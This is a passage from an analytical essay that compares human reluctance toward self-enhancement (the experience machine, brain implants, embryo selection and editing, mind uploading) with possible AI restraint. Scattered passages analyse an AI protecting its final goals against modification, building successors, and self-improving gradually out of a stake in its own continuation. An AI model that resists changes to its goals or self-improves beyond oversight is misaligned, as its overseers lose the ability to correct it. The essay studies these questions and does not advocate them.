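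Felipe De Brigard suspected that people decline the experience machine partly because they are used to the lives they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?* (2010), he reversed the choice. He asked 72 students to imagine learning that their lives so far had been an experience machine's simulation, and that they could stay in it or leave for reality. He varied what he told them about their real lives:

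| Life outside the machine | Share who chose to stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| No description | 46% |
| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Half of the Monaco group chose to stay. Nearly all the students would have left if they had cared only about contact with reality, and most of the Monaco group would have left if they had cared only about pleasant experiences, assuming they found the artist's life attractive. In a further version, De Brigard told participants only that the life outside was not at all like the one they knew, and a majority stayed. He concluded that a preference for the status quo explains much of the usual reluctance to plug in.

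The experiment is small, with about 24 students in each group. A student who leaves also gives up her parents, friends and plans, or at least the only versions of them she has known, so she might stay out of loyalty to them. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, offered people a less disruptive choice, a pill that would improve their overall functioning. Most would take the pill, although most declined the experience machine. People who are attached to a familiar life may therefore still accept greater ability if they can keep that life.

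### When attachment is a reason

De Brigard's result leaves open whether preferring one's present life is a mistake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) that people have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when somewhat better replacements are available. A woman who refuses to exchange her old friend for a wittier and more generous stranger is not making a mistake, because she values this friend rather than having the best possible one. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel applied the idea to status quo bias and argued that the bias is sometimes fully rational.

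Someone could value her own mind, with its particular memory and habits of thought, in the same way. This would answer the reversal test by explaining why she rejects a change in either direction. But if valuing her mind as it is justified refusing every change, it would also justify refusing to go to university or learn to read, both of which change a mind a great deal. Cohen's principle gives existing value some extra weight without forbidding improvement, and that weight may be small for a trait such as a poor memory for names.

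An agent can have reason to refuse changes to its final goals even if it has no attachment to staying as it is. The mother from the first section refuses a pill that would leave her content and indifferent to her children. She would also refuse one that made her so devoted to them that she neglected everyone else. She judges both pills by what she cares about now, and by that standard both make things worse. Bostrom and Ord's test is poor at detecting bias here, because an agent's present goals will usually seem best when the agent judges by those goals. An AI could give the same explanation for protecting its final goals, but not for refusing a faster search routine that left them unchanged.

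### Tools outside the head

Many people who would refuse a brain chip for processing information use a phone for the same purpose all day. AI assistants have extended this habit to serious decisions. In a January 2026 SSRS poll of 1,007 American adults, about half of those who used AI relied on it for important health decisions (*Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*). But only 42% of all respondents were open to AI as part of their medical care, down from 52% in 2024.

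Pew's 2021 survey suggests that people resist enhancement largely when it involves a change inside the body. People already search the internet on their phones, but 42% opposed a brain implant that would let them do it by thought, while 25% were in favour. Respondents were much more relaxed about robotic exoskeletons that workers would wear to lift heavy loads, which 62% said were no different from other ways people try to better themselves. By contrast, 63% said that brain chips meddled with nature.

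It is sensible to treat phones and implants differently, because a person can put a phone in a drawer, replace it when it breaks and use it without an operation. But Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that the skull is not a principled boundary for the mind. They described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories. On their view, the notebook is part of his mind. If so, people who rely constantly on their phones have already accepted a form of cognitive enhancement, and may have let it gradually alter their interests and habits without deciding to.

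For AI restraint, the distinction between inner and outer changes matters more than the size of the majority against chips. An AI that shared this human preference might refuse any change to its weights but accept better tools, a larger external memory and more computing power. It might also help build a successor, since that would leave its own weights unchanged. Its reluctance would prevent an intelligence explosion only if none of these routes led to more intelligent systems.

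## Choosing and editing embryos

Having a child is the nearest human counterpart to building a successor. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, can already choose among their embryos by genetic score, and several companies hope to edit embryos. Neither practice changes the parents' own minds, so a parent who declines is not protecting her own mind from change.

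### How selection and editing differ

According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), a clinic in a typical IVF cycle collects 10 to 20 eggs, fertilises the mature ones and grows the embryos for five or six days. Technicians can then take a few cells from each embryo and read the DNA. Clinics already look for faults in single genes, such as the one that causes sickle cell disease. A polygenic score instead adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to estimate the risk of a common disease or the likely level of a trait such as height or IQ. The parents compare the scores and decide which embryo to implant.

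Selection determines which of a couple's possible children will be born without changing any embryo's DNA, so the gain depends on how much the embryos differ. Suppose a score's predictions for one couple's embryos follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three IQ points. The highest of five embryos will then be, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 3.5 points. With ten embryos, the gain would be only about 4.6 points. One round of selection therefore falls far short of radical enhancement.

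Editing changes the DNA of a particular embryo and could give it variants that neither parent has. The best-known tool, Crispr-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen point. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists try to make it copy a corrected sequence they have supplied. If they edit a fertilised egg, the cell copies the change each time it divides, so the change reaches the germline cells, which produce the child's eggs or sperm, and the child can pass it on. By contrast, Casgevy, a Crispr treatment for sickle cell disease that US regulators approved in 2023, alters only cells outside the germline, so the patient's children do not inherit the change.

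Descendants can inherit a mistake too. Crispr sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and the cell can repair the cut badly or even lose a whole chromosome. Crispr may also edit some of an embryo's cells and miss others, which a clinic cannot reliably detect because it can safely test only a few cells. Newer tools that avoid cutting both strands of the DNA should make fewer errors. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) reports that a Columbia University team edited early human embryos with far less chromosome damage than in earlier experiments. Dieter Egli, who led the work, says the method is not ready for use in reproduction.

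### Opinions about editing and choices between embryos

In spring 2018, Pew Research Center (2018) asked 2,537 American adults about changing a baby's genes. Most thought this appropriate for treating a serious condition that the baby would have at birth (72%) or for lowering the risk of a serious disease later in life (60%). Only 19% thought it appropriate for making a baby more intelligent, and this share was small even among people who knew a lot about science. People may be stricter about a baby's mind than about an adult's, since 39% in Pew's 2016 survey approved of implants that would give people much better abilities, but the two questions were different.

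In August 2026, Edmond Awad and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* with what looks like the opposite result. The journal accepted the design before they collected any data, so they could not change their hypotheses to fit the results. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's press release, *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, the researchers divided 1,467 American adults into two groups. They asked 735 people whether they would test embryos for each of four attributes. The other 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and chose one from each pair.

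| Attribute | Share who would test for it | Fall in the likelihood of choosing an embryo with a raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 percentage points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 percentage points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 percentage points |

The falls in people's likelihood of choosing an embryo are relative to one with an average risk. People avoided a raised risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a raised risk of heart disease, and much more strongly than a raised risk of vision impairment. La Opinión de Málaga's *¿Elegir embriones por su inteligencia?* (2026) gives averages for the two non-medical traits, low IQ and antisocial behaviour. In the United States, 61% were willing to test for them, and a raised risk made people 34 points less likely to choose an embryo. Among 623 adults in China, the fall was 41 points.

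Wording probably explains part of the contrast with Pew's result. Pew asked about making a baby more intelligent, while Awad and colleagues asked about avoiding low IQ. A mother might think it vain to want a brilliant child, but feel obliged to spare her child a disadvantage. Awad and colleagues think wording may also explain much of the gap between their 61% and the lower figures in earlier surveys. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* describes one of these surveys, in which only about a third of American adults approved of using embryo scores to predict traits unrelated to disease.

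The two tasks also differed. Pew's respondents judged a practice in general and could reject it without giving anything up. Participants in the choice experiment had to choose one of the two embryos to implant, and they were given the genetic information whether they wanted it or not. Even a weak preference can decide between two embryos that are otherwise similar. The 32-point fall is good evidence that people care about a child's intelligence, but it does not show that they would have paid for a test or started IVF to influence it.

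Awad attributes the gap between wanting information and using it to "deliberate ignorance". A couple who never ask for an IQ score can leave the matter to chance. Once they have the score, ignoring it is also a decision, and they may feel responsible for the result. If this is right, couples are reluctant to test partly because they don't want that responsibility, and a clinic that reported every score by default would remove much of their reluctance.

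Opinions about editing also depend on the exact question. In a Pew survey of 20 countries, discussed in Undark, a majority in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious condition a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of them called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, although the treatment depends on that research.

None of these people were choosing among their own embryos in a clinic. The experiment also presented each risk in the same clear format, which made predictions about behaviour and IQ seem more reliable than they are. Even so, the results weaken the first premise of the analogy, that many humans decline radical enhancement or say they would. If people are this much more willing to use information they are given than to ask for it, polls on abstract questions may overstate how many would decline a real offer.

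### What companies sell

Genomic Prediction began selling polygenic embryo scores in 2019, and several American companies now compete with it. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes three of them. Orchid Health reports only health risks, Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye colour, baldness and left-handedness. The companies say they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, and that dozens or possibly hundreds of children have been born as a result.

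Orchid charges $2,500 per embryo. Another company, Heliospect, charges up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos, according to *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil'* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026). Parents must also pay for IVF, which costs at least $15,000 per cycle and is physically gruelling.

The companies' claims about IQ vary. An image of Nucleus's app on its website shows a gain of two points. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from Herasight's predictor at six to nine points and reports that Herasight has accused Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions. In NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?*, researchers who assessed embryo scores by the standards for medical screening tests describe the likely benefits as vanishingly small, perhaps a few IQ points and one to three centimetres of height.

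Scores may work better across a population than within a family, which is one reason for caution. Researchers develop them by comparing large numbers of people, and those with similar genes often live in the same regions and have similar social and economic circumstances. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out that some of what looks like a genetic effect reflects these circumstances. Embryos from one couple would mostly grow up in the same circumstances, so this part of the score cannot help the couple choose between them. The scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry is poorly represented in the data, which come mostly from people of European ancestry.

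Genes that affect one trait often affect others. The researchers in NDTV's article warn that selecting for educational achievement might also raise the risk of bipolar disorder. The first children are still very young, so it will be decades before anyone can check predictions about diseases of old age.

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that polygenic embryo screening was unproven and that clinics should not use it for now. Martschenko and Trejo call the service "little more than snake oil" for most traits and diseases, but expect the scores to become more accurate in the coming decades. Porneso (2026) writes in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that the technology has exposed a divide among scientists. But parents who decline to have embryos scored for IQ today have a good reason unrelated to identity, because the service is expensive and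 the gain is small and uncertain.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Embryo editing is still at the research stage. The start-up Preventive raised $30 million to study how to do it safely. Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025) describes this as the largest known investment in the field. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that one founder, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which hopes to prove that the potential benefits of editing disease-causing genes outweigh the risks.

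Preventive and Origin Genomics both say they aim to prevent disease. But most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can use IVF and choose an embryo without it. If every embryo was certain to inherit the disease, editing would be the only way to have a healthy, genetically related child. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that this applied to fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Max Berry, co-founder of the biotechnology company Nucleostream, concluded in a slide at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that germline modification "is Only for Enhancement". Geneticists doubt that editing would work well for intelligence, which depends on a great many genes and on upbringing.

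The law is a more immediate obstacle. For about a decade, a rider to Congress's annual spending bills has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos. In practice, this makes it illegal to begin a pregnancy with one in the United States as long as Congress keeps renewing the rider. Berry suggested going abroad and thought a well-funded team could probably succeed within 12 to 24 months. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy estimated that the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

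Rules on selection vary more. American companies can sell polygenic scores with little regulation, whereas Britain, Germany and France have banned this kind of selection, although loopholes remain (Live Science, 2026). Because of these bans, low use in those countries would be weak evidence about what parents want.

### The example of IVF

Companies that sell embryo scores often point out that some people condemned IVF as dangerous at first. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in 1978. By 2023, IVF accounted for 2.6% of births in the United States, or about 96,000 babies. These numbers don't measure opinion, and people who object to IVF need not use it. But clinics could hardly offer it on this scale if most doctors and patients still thought it reckless.

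A plausible explanation is that people had feared IVF would harm the children it produced, and those children turned out to be healthy. This fear belongs under bodily risk in the first section's table, although here the risk is to the child. Such reluctance fades when experience shows that a procedure is safe. An AI that declined to build a successor because the process was unreliable might likewise change its mind after a few successes.

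First births do not always have this effect. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. According to *Build-A-Baby*, in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, his experiment remains the only publicly known case of edited embryos leading to births. Eight years later, scientific bodies still consider the technique too unsafe to use for pregnancies. His experiment also offered the parents much less than IVF offers infertile couples, who might otherwise have no genetically related child.

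IVF is a treatment for infertility, and couples who use it usually want a child much like any other. Its history is therefore a better guide to what happens when people are nervous about an unfamiliar procedure than to whether they will come to accept choosing a child's abilities.

Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and technology at Arizona State University, expects that many parents would use embryo editing reluctantly. He imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and could change a future child's skin colour. The parent might find the idea abhorrent and still feel obliged to do it. If enough families choose embryos for intelligence, others may feel the same pressure, even if they had told pollsters they opposed the practice.

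### Parents and successors

Choosing an embryo is like training several new AI systems and keeping the best one, while editing an embryo is like changing the design of a single new system. Both produce a new person or system and leave the maker unchanged. A germline edit can also affect later generations, much as a change to one AI might affect every system it goes on to build.

A mother who edits an embryo therefore does not risk losing her self or changing her own values, the two causes of refusal in the analogy's second premise. But she may fear that the child will not share her values, much as an AI might worry about its successor's goals.

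There is little sign that parents decline genetic enhancement for this reason. In Pew's 2018 survey, 58% thought gene editing would very likely increase inequality because only the wealthy could afford it, 54% thought some people would very likely use it in morally unacceptable ways, and 46% thought people would very likely use it before fully understanding its health effects. These are worries about society and safety, not about whether a child will agree with its parents. But polls may miss that worry. A Dutch consortium that reviewed a decade of research on public attitudes to germline editing found that the studies often asked for people's opinions without exploring the values behind them.

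Specialists raise other concerns about the child. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, worries that parents could unknowingly choose an embryo prone to a disease the test had missed. The bioethicist James Tabery fears for children whose parents paid for them to be clever and are then disappointed. His concern comes closest to a worry about a mismatch between maker and successor, but here the problem is that parents expect too much, which puts the child at risk.

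People avoided an embryo slightly more for antisocial behaviour than for low IQ, which is the best evidence that they care about a future child's character. Whether they were thinking of harm to the child or to other people, their concern about character was a reason to use genetic information rather than refuse it. Kian Sadeghi, who runs Nucleus, says that parents want a child who is "like a better version of themselves", which is a sales pitch but fits the result. A maker may be more willing to create a successor if it can influence the successor's character.

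Ordinary parenthood is further evidence that fear of a successor with different values often doesn't stop people from creating one. People have always had children without knowing what those children would believe, and many children reject their parents' religion or politics.

But parents can accept this uncertainty more easily than an AI might. A child begins helpless, spends years under its parents' influence, and usually grows up to have roughly the same abilities as other people. Even a gain of nine IQ points would not let a child overpower everyone who disagreed with it. An AI that built a far more capable successor might lack these protections, although it could test the successor thoroughly before releasing it, which a clinic cannot do with an embryo. Parents also tend to love their children for their own sake, and may be glad a child exists even if that child opposes everything they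 worked for. An AI that built a successor only to pursue its own goals would have no comparable reason to accept one that abandoned those goals.

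## Uploading a mind into a computer

Many people expect that uploading, the transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer, would kill them and that a program with their memories would carry on without them. This is a fear about numerical identity, and few people believe that a pill or an implant would replace them with someone else in this way. Uploading is also the human case most like an AI's situation, since an AI already runs on a computer and its developer can move, copy or alter it.

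Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from his paper on the singularity, that humans will probably have to leave their biological brains behind to match the speed and capacity of machines. An upload would not have to be more intelligent than the original, but once a mind is software, engineers could run it faster and enhance it. Nobody has uploaded a human mind, so the evidence about who would refuse, and why, consists of opinions and thought experiments.

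### Three ways to upload

The methods Chalmers describes differ mainly in what happens to the brain. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze the brain and record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, destroying it in the process. They then load this information into a computer, which simulates how the neurons behave.

In gradual uploading, tiny devices enter a living brain, and each attaches itself to one neuron. The device learns to respond as the neuron does and then replaces it. The devices move on to other neurons until they have replaced the whole brain, and the person may be awake throughout.

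Nondestructive uploading copies the brain and leaves it intact, so the person then exists alongside an upload that remembers being that person. One method would need a scanner that could record the fine detail of brain activity from outside the skull, which Chalmers did not foresee in the near future. The tiny devices could in principle be used instead, if they learned how each neuron behaved and left it in place.

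### What philosophers and the public think

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 1,000 answered a question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that this would be death, 28% chose survival and 18% gave some other answer. Philosophers were much more evenly divided about living for ever, with 45% saying they would choose it and 41% saying they would not.

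The result is surprising because 44% of the philosophers favoured a psychological view of personal identity, on which a person survives if her memories and character continue in the right way. Only 19% favoured a biological view, on which her brain or body has to survive. The psychological view seems to allow a person to survive uploading, so some of its supporters probably doubt that a computer could be conscious. Only 40% said that a person dies in a teletransporter, which destroys her and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. This also suggests that doubts about computer consciousness matter, since a teletransporter destroys the original as thoroughly as uploading does. The comparison is rough because most of those surveyed could skip the uploading question.

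The best evidence on the general public's views comes from Finland. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies in which a total of 952 people read about a scientist uploading himself. He injects himself with tiny machines that replace his neurons one by one and copy the function of each to a computer. His body falls limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then rated his conduct on seven-point scales, such as whether it was irresponsible or should be illegal.

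In a pilot study of 268 Americans, religious people condemned the scientist more and science fiction fans condemned him less. Science fiction fans also condemned him less in the next study, of 160 visitors to a public library in Espoo. In this study, Laakasuo and colleagues randomly varied whether the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no detectable difference, though with about 40 people per version the study could have missed a small one.

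With another 221 library visitors, they varied whether the scientist's heart stopped as well as his brain, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. Neither change affected how people judged him. In this version he swallowed a capsule instead of using a needle, in case the injection had been putting people off. In all four studies, people who cared more about moral purity, meaning decency and the avoidance of degradation, were more likely to condemn him.

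People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, such as overhearing strangers having sex, also condemned him more. This link appeared in both the second library study and a study of 303 Finnish students. Among the students, each extra point on the sexual disgust scale was associated with about 0.17 points less approval, and each extra point of interest in science fiction with about 0.21 points more. Together with purity, these two measures explained only about 9% of the variation in approval. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021), Laakasuo says his group has repeatedly found the link with sexual disgust and cannot explain it.

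These studies provide little evidence about fear for one's own survival. In the story, the scientist wakes up in the computer, so participants who thought the upload would be a different person had to set that belief aside. Participants were also judging the morality of someone else's act, which might not have matched their own willingness to upload. The results therefore concern moral disapproval, one of the causes in the first section's table, more than loss of self.

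There are some signs that people saw uploading as a way to avoid death. Those who were more anxious about dying approved of it slightly more, although the link was no longer statistically significant once Laakasuo and colleagues controlled for sexual disgust. They also conclude that people who condemn suicide were more favourable to uploading. But they describe high scores on the suicide scale as meaning approval, in which case their result would mean that people who condemn suicide were less favourable to uploading.

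### Whether the person would survive

Biological theories of consciousness imply that computers cannot be conscious. If so, uploading ends a person's experience, however well the program imitates her. Functionalist theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, not on what they are made of, so a computer with the right organisation could be conscious.

Chalmers defends the functionalist answer by imagining a gradual upload, in which artificial neurons replace a person's own one at a time. If each artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did, she will behave as before and report that nothing has changed. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly when one particular neuron is replaced, but it is hard to believe that so much could depend on one neuron. It might fade slowly, but then she would be losing most of her experience while sincerely denying it. Chalmers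 thinks it far more plausible that her consciousness remains throughout. The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, and that nobody could be so badly wrong about her own experience.

A conscious upload might still be someone else. An identical twin who matched Chalmers molecule for molecule would have the same kind of experiences as he does, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. His argument for the pessimistic view of uploading concerns a man called Dave:

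1. If a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, the upload is not Dave.
2. If the upload is not Dave when his brain survives, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his brain.
3. So if a scan destroys Dave's brain, the upload is not Dave.

Most people would accept the first premise, because the man who gets up from the scanner has the obvious claim to Dave's house and friends. The second is plausible because it seems that destroying one thing cannot turn another into Dave. But it is false under closest-continuer theories, on which Dave is whichever later being continues him most closely. That is the man if he lives and the upload if he does not. A drawback of these theories is that Dave's survival in the computer may depend on whether a technician in another room destroys his body.

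For the optimistic view, Chalmers imagines that doctors replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months:

1. Replacing 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do the same job leaves him the same person.
2. If each replacement leaves him the same person, he is still Dave after 100 of them.
3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.
4. If he survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he would also survive one that took hours, or seconds, or no time at all.
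5. So Dave survives even instant destructive uploading.

Someone might object that many harmless steps can add up to a fatal change, just as removing one grain at a time eventually gets rid of a heap of sand. Perhaps Dave survives to a lesser degree each month. Chalmers answers that the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them.

He considers the fourth step more doubtful. If an owner replaces a ship's planks one at a time, it plausibly remains the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is a new ship. Dave may likewise keep his identity because circuits replace his brain in stages, and instant uploading has no such stages. The argument can also be reversed. A pessimist who is sure that instant uploading kills, and sees no difference in principle between instant and gradual uploading, will conclude that gradual uploading kills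 too.

Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and would gladly choose it if the alternative was staying in a biological brain that was growing ever slower by comparison. He thinks a person would plausibly also survive radical enhancement, even if they ended up with a wholly different cognitive architecture, as long as the components changed one at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last.

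This would matter to an AI with a stake in its own continuation, because it suggests that the AI could become much more intelligent through many small revisions, none of which it had reason to regard as fatal. But the method protects numerical identity much better than values. Each version's goals might differ only slightly from those of the version before, and the hundredth might still pursue goals that the first would have fought.

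### Schneider's warning

The philosopher Susan Schneider is more cautious about gradual replacement. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she imagines, speaking to Horgan, a shop that sells brain enhancements. One package, Merge, transfers all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. If the self depends on a well-functioning brain, Schneider says, a customer who replaces too much of it with microchips "will at some point" kill herself. She calls this "brain drain". Chips might also be unable to support consciousness, in which case even one in the wrong place could diminish the customer's conscious experience.

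Both warnings are conditional. Schneider does not claim to know that the self depends on the brain in this way, and she gives no figure for how much replacement is too much. Chalmers's example makes her position harder to defend, since any threshold implies that replacing one more neuron could kill a person. She replies, in essence, that nobody knows which theory of the self is right and that a mistake would be fatal. She would prefer slow, biological enhancements.

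Her own choices show that such a refusal can be conditional, since a person who fears ceasing to exist may still accept some risk of it to get other things she wants. If she had a month to live because of a brain tumour, she might try some brain chips and hope that brain drain did not occur. After hundreds of years of being herself, she might also want a change and accept enhancement even knowing that it could end her existence.

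### When the original is still alive

Nondestructive uploading makes every theory of survival harder to defend, because the original person is still alive afterwards. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, discusses an example from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but when the scan ends he is still lying in the tube, still ill, and the android will have the healthy life he wanted.

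Schneider uses the story to argue against patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information processing and survives wherever that pattern continues. Both the man and the android have the pattern, but two individuals cannot both be Jake. She considers also requiring that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Under that requirement, the man in the tube remains Jake and the android is someone new.

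That requirement solves the problem of the copy, but it also means that Jake cannot survive by being scanned. Schneider thinks it rules out every kind of uploading. Whether it rules out gradual replacement, in which the brain stays in the skull and changes part by part, is less clear. To reject gradual replacement, she needs her other claim, that a person cannot survive losing too much of their biological brain.

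Chalmers's gradual method does better as long as there is only one Dave, and it might get him into the computer alive. But once the replacement is complete, Dave is software and can be copied. His doctors could save his state, switch him off and start two computers from the same file. Neither resulting Dave would have a better claim than the other to be the man who was switched off.

Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to worry about which of the two is Dave. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he considered a person whose brain halves go into two bodies, each of which wakes up with that person's memories and character. She cannot be identical to both, because they are different people. But either half alone would have counted as survival, so it would be odd to think this outcome as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, not numerical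 identity. These are the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to someone in the future, and they can link her to more than one person.

Chalmers considers the optimist's best reply to the pessimistic argument to be that Dave may not be identical to the upload, but he has what matters in survival whether or not the scan destroys his brain. The reply is most convincing before the scan, when everything Dave remembers and intends is about to continue in the computer. It is less comforting to Jake the day after his scan, because the android has none of his memories since then and will outlive him. Parfit thought that being destroyed and then replicated would be about as good as ordinary survival, but few people in Jake's position would find that easy to believe.

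Parfit's view also leaves open who would keep Dave's house. Chalmers notes that if two beings are linked to Dave in the way that matters, it is uncomfortable to say that only one has his rights. Anyone who accepted copying would need new customs and laws as well as a new attitude to death.

On Parfit's view, the fear of not surviving is optional. Someone can understand that an upload would not be numerically the same person and still see no reason to refuse. Schneider describes an even more relaxed attitude, open to people who think the self is an illusion. They believe they have no self to lose, and might enhance themselves because they want the universe to contain more intelligent beings. An AI could reason in either way without first having to overcome an evolved fear of death.

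### Refusing because one's values would change

Even someone certain she would survive uploading might refuse because of how her values might change afterward. A faithful upload would start with the original's values. But it might then live at many times human speed, in an artificial body or a simulated world and among copies of itself, and living that way could change almost anyone's values.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot make some choices of this kind rationally in the usual way. They would normally imagine what each option would be like for them, judge how good it would be, allow for how likely it is, and pick the best. Paul asks the reader to imagine having the chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and irreversible, and friends who have made it say that life as a vampire is wonderful and that no human could understand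 it.

The ordinary method has two problems here. A human cannot know what being a vampire is like without becoming one, so she cannot judge how good it would be for her. Becoming one would also change her preferences. Drinking blood may horrify her now, but she would love it as a vampire. Her vampire friends' enthusiasm does not settle the matter, because they are judging by preferences she has yet to decide whether to acquire.

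Uploading has all these features. But Paul's argument undermines a confident "no" as much as a confident "yes", so it does not favour refusal. She suggests that people can instead choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life and its preferences would be like, and accept or decline accordingly.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has replied that decision theory can handle both difficulties. A person who does not know how much she would enjoy a new life can treat this like any other uncertainty and look at how similar people found the change. If her preferences may change, he proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that she give some weight to the values of her past and future selves as well as to her present values.

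As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a woman rates her present life 8 out of 10 and life as an upload 2. If she stays as she is, her later self will give the same ratings, so staying scores 8. If she uploads, her later self will rate the new life 9. If the later self's rating has weight *w* and her present rating has weight 1 − *w*, uploading scores 2(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 2 + 7*w*. This exceeds 8 only if *w* is more than about 0.86. She can therefore rationally refuse unless she cares far more about what the upload will want than about what she wants now.

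The calculation requires comparing the two selves' scores on one scale, which is difficult, and it does not determine the right value of *w*. Paul also objects to relying on evidence about other people. She argues that someone who bases the largest decisions of her life on statistics is no longer choosing from her own point of view.

The difficulty of imagining a new life may barely affect an AI. If its final goals concern the outside world, it needs to predict what a modified version would do, not how being that version would feel, and it may be able to run one in a test and watch. The change in preferences is still a problem. An AI committed to goal preservation would in effect set *w* at zero and reject any change that conflicted with its present goals, however satisfied the modified version would be.

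### How a few willing uploads could dominate

Even if most people refused to be uploaded, it might make little difference to the outcome. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that scientists learn to emulate brains before anyone can build human-level AI. Human skills would still be valuable, so investors could profit by funding uploads that work. He thinks some people would volunteer even if the process destroyed their brains.

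His example is a contract lawyer who has uploaded. An investor offers to lend a copy of her the price of a new computer to run on. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on the wages left after loan repayments. The copy is already trained and can start work at once. As more copies are made, lawyers' wages fall towards the lowest amount any one such upload will accept. Many of the lawyers who refused to upload or copy themselves lose their jobs, and a large fraction of all contract lawyers are now copies of one woman.

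The number of volunteers matters little, as a calculation with illustrative figures (not Hanson's) shows. Suppose that almost all of 8 billion people refuse, but the few who accept also allow copying, and the number of their copies doubles at regular intervals.

| People who accept | Number of volunteers | Doublings until their copies outnumber everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 |
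| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 30 |

If the number of copies doubles once a year, 8,000 volunteers would take 20 years to become about 8 billion copies, and eight volunteers would take 30. Making acceptance a thousand times rarer therefore delays the result by only a decade. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, which discusses Hanson's later book on the subject, also attributes the uploads' power to their speed. If each copy ran eight times as fast as a human brain, the copies could do as much thinking as 8 billion people three years sooner.

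The doubling might stall for lack of money. Suppose a copy costs $20,000 to make, earns $60,000 a year and needs $10,000 a year for electricity and upkeep. Its surplus in the first year would pay for two more copies. But as copies fill the available jobs, wages fall. At $12,000 a year, a copy would need ten years to pay for another, even without interest on the loan. Growth would continue only if the economy created new work, the hardware became cheaper, or lenders were very patient.

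Running an uploaded mind also takes energy. Hanson estimates that a very small upload, with a body about 7 millimetres tall and running some 260 times as fast as a person, would use about 16 watts. Eight billion of these would use 128 gigawatts, roughly the output of 128 large nuclear reactors. His estimate assumes a type of molecular-scale mechanical computer that existed only as a design when he wrote.

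Hanson's conclusion requires copying to be fast and cheap, lenders to finance it, employers to want the work and governments to allow it. He expects many governments to be tempted to ban copying, but argues that some country would eventually permit it unless all of them agreed to a ban, and that people might copy uploads secretly anyway. An upload's refusal to be copied might not protect it. Hanson warns that thieves who obtained one copy could make millions more and force them to work.

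The assumption about employers is now the least plausible. Hanson assumed that AI would be harder to build than uploads, so an emulated lawyer would have no AI competitor. If ordinary AI systems can do the same work more cheaply, investors have much less reason to pay for copies of people.

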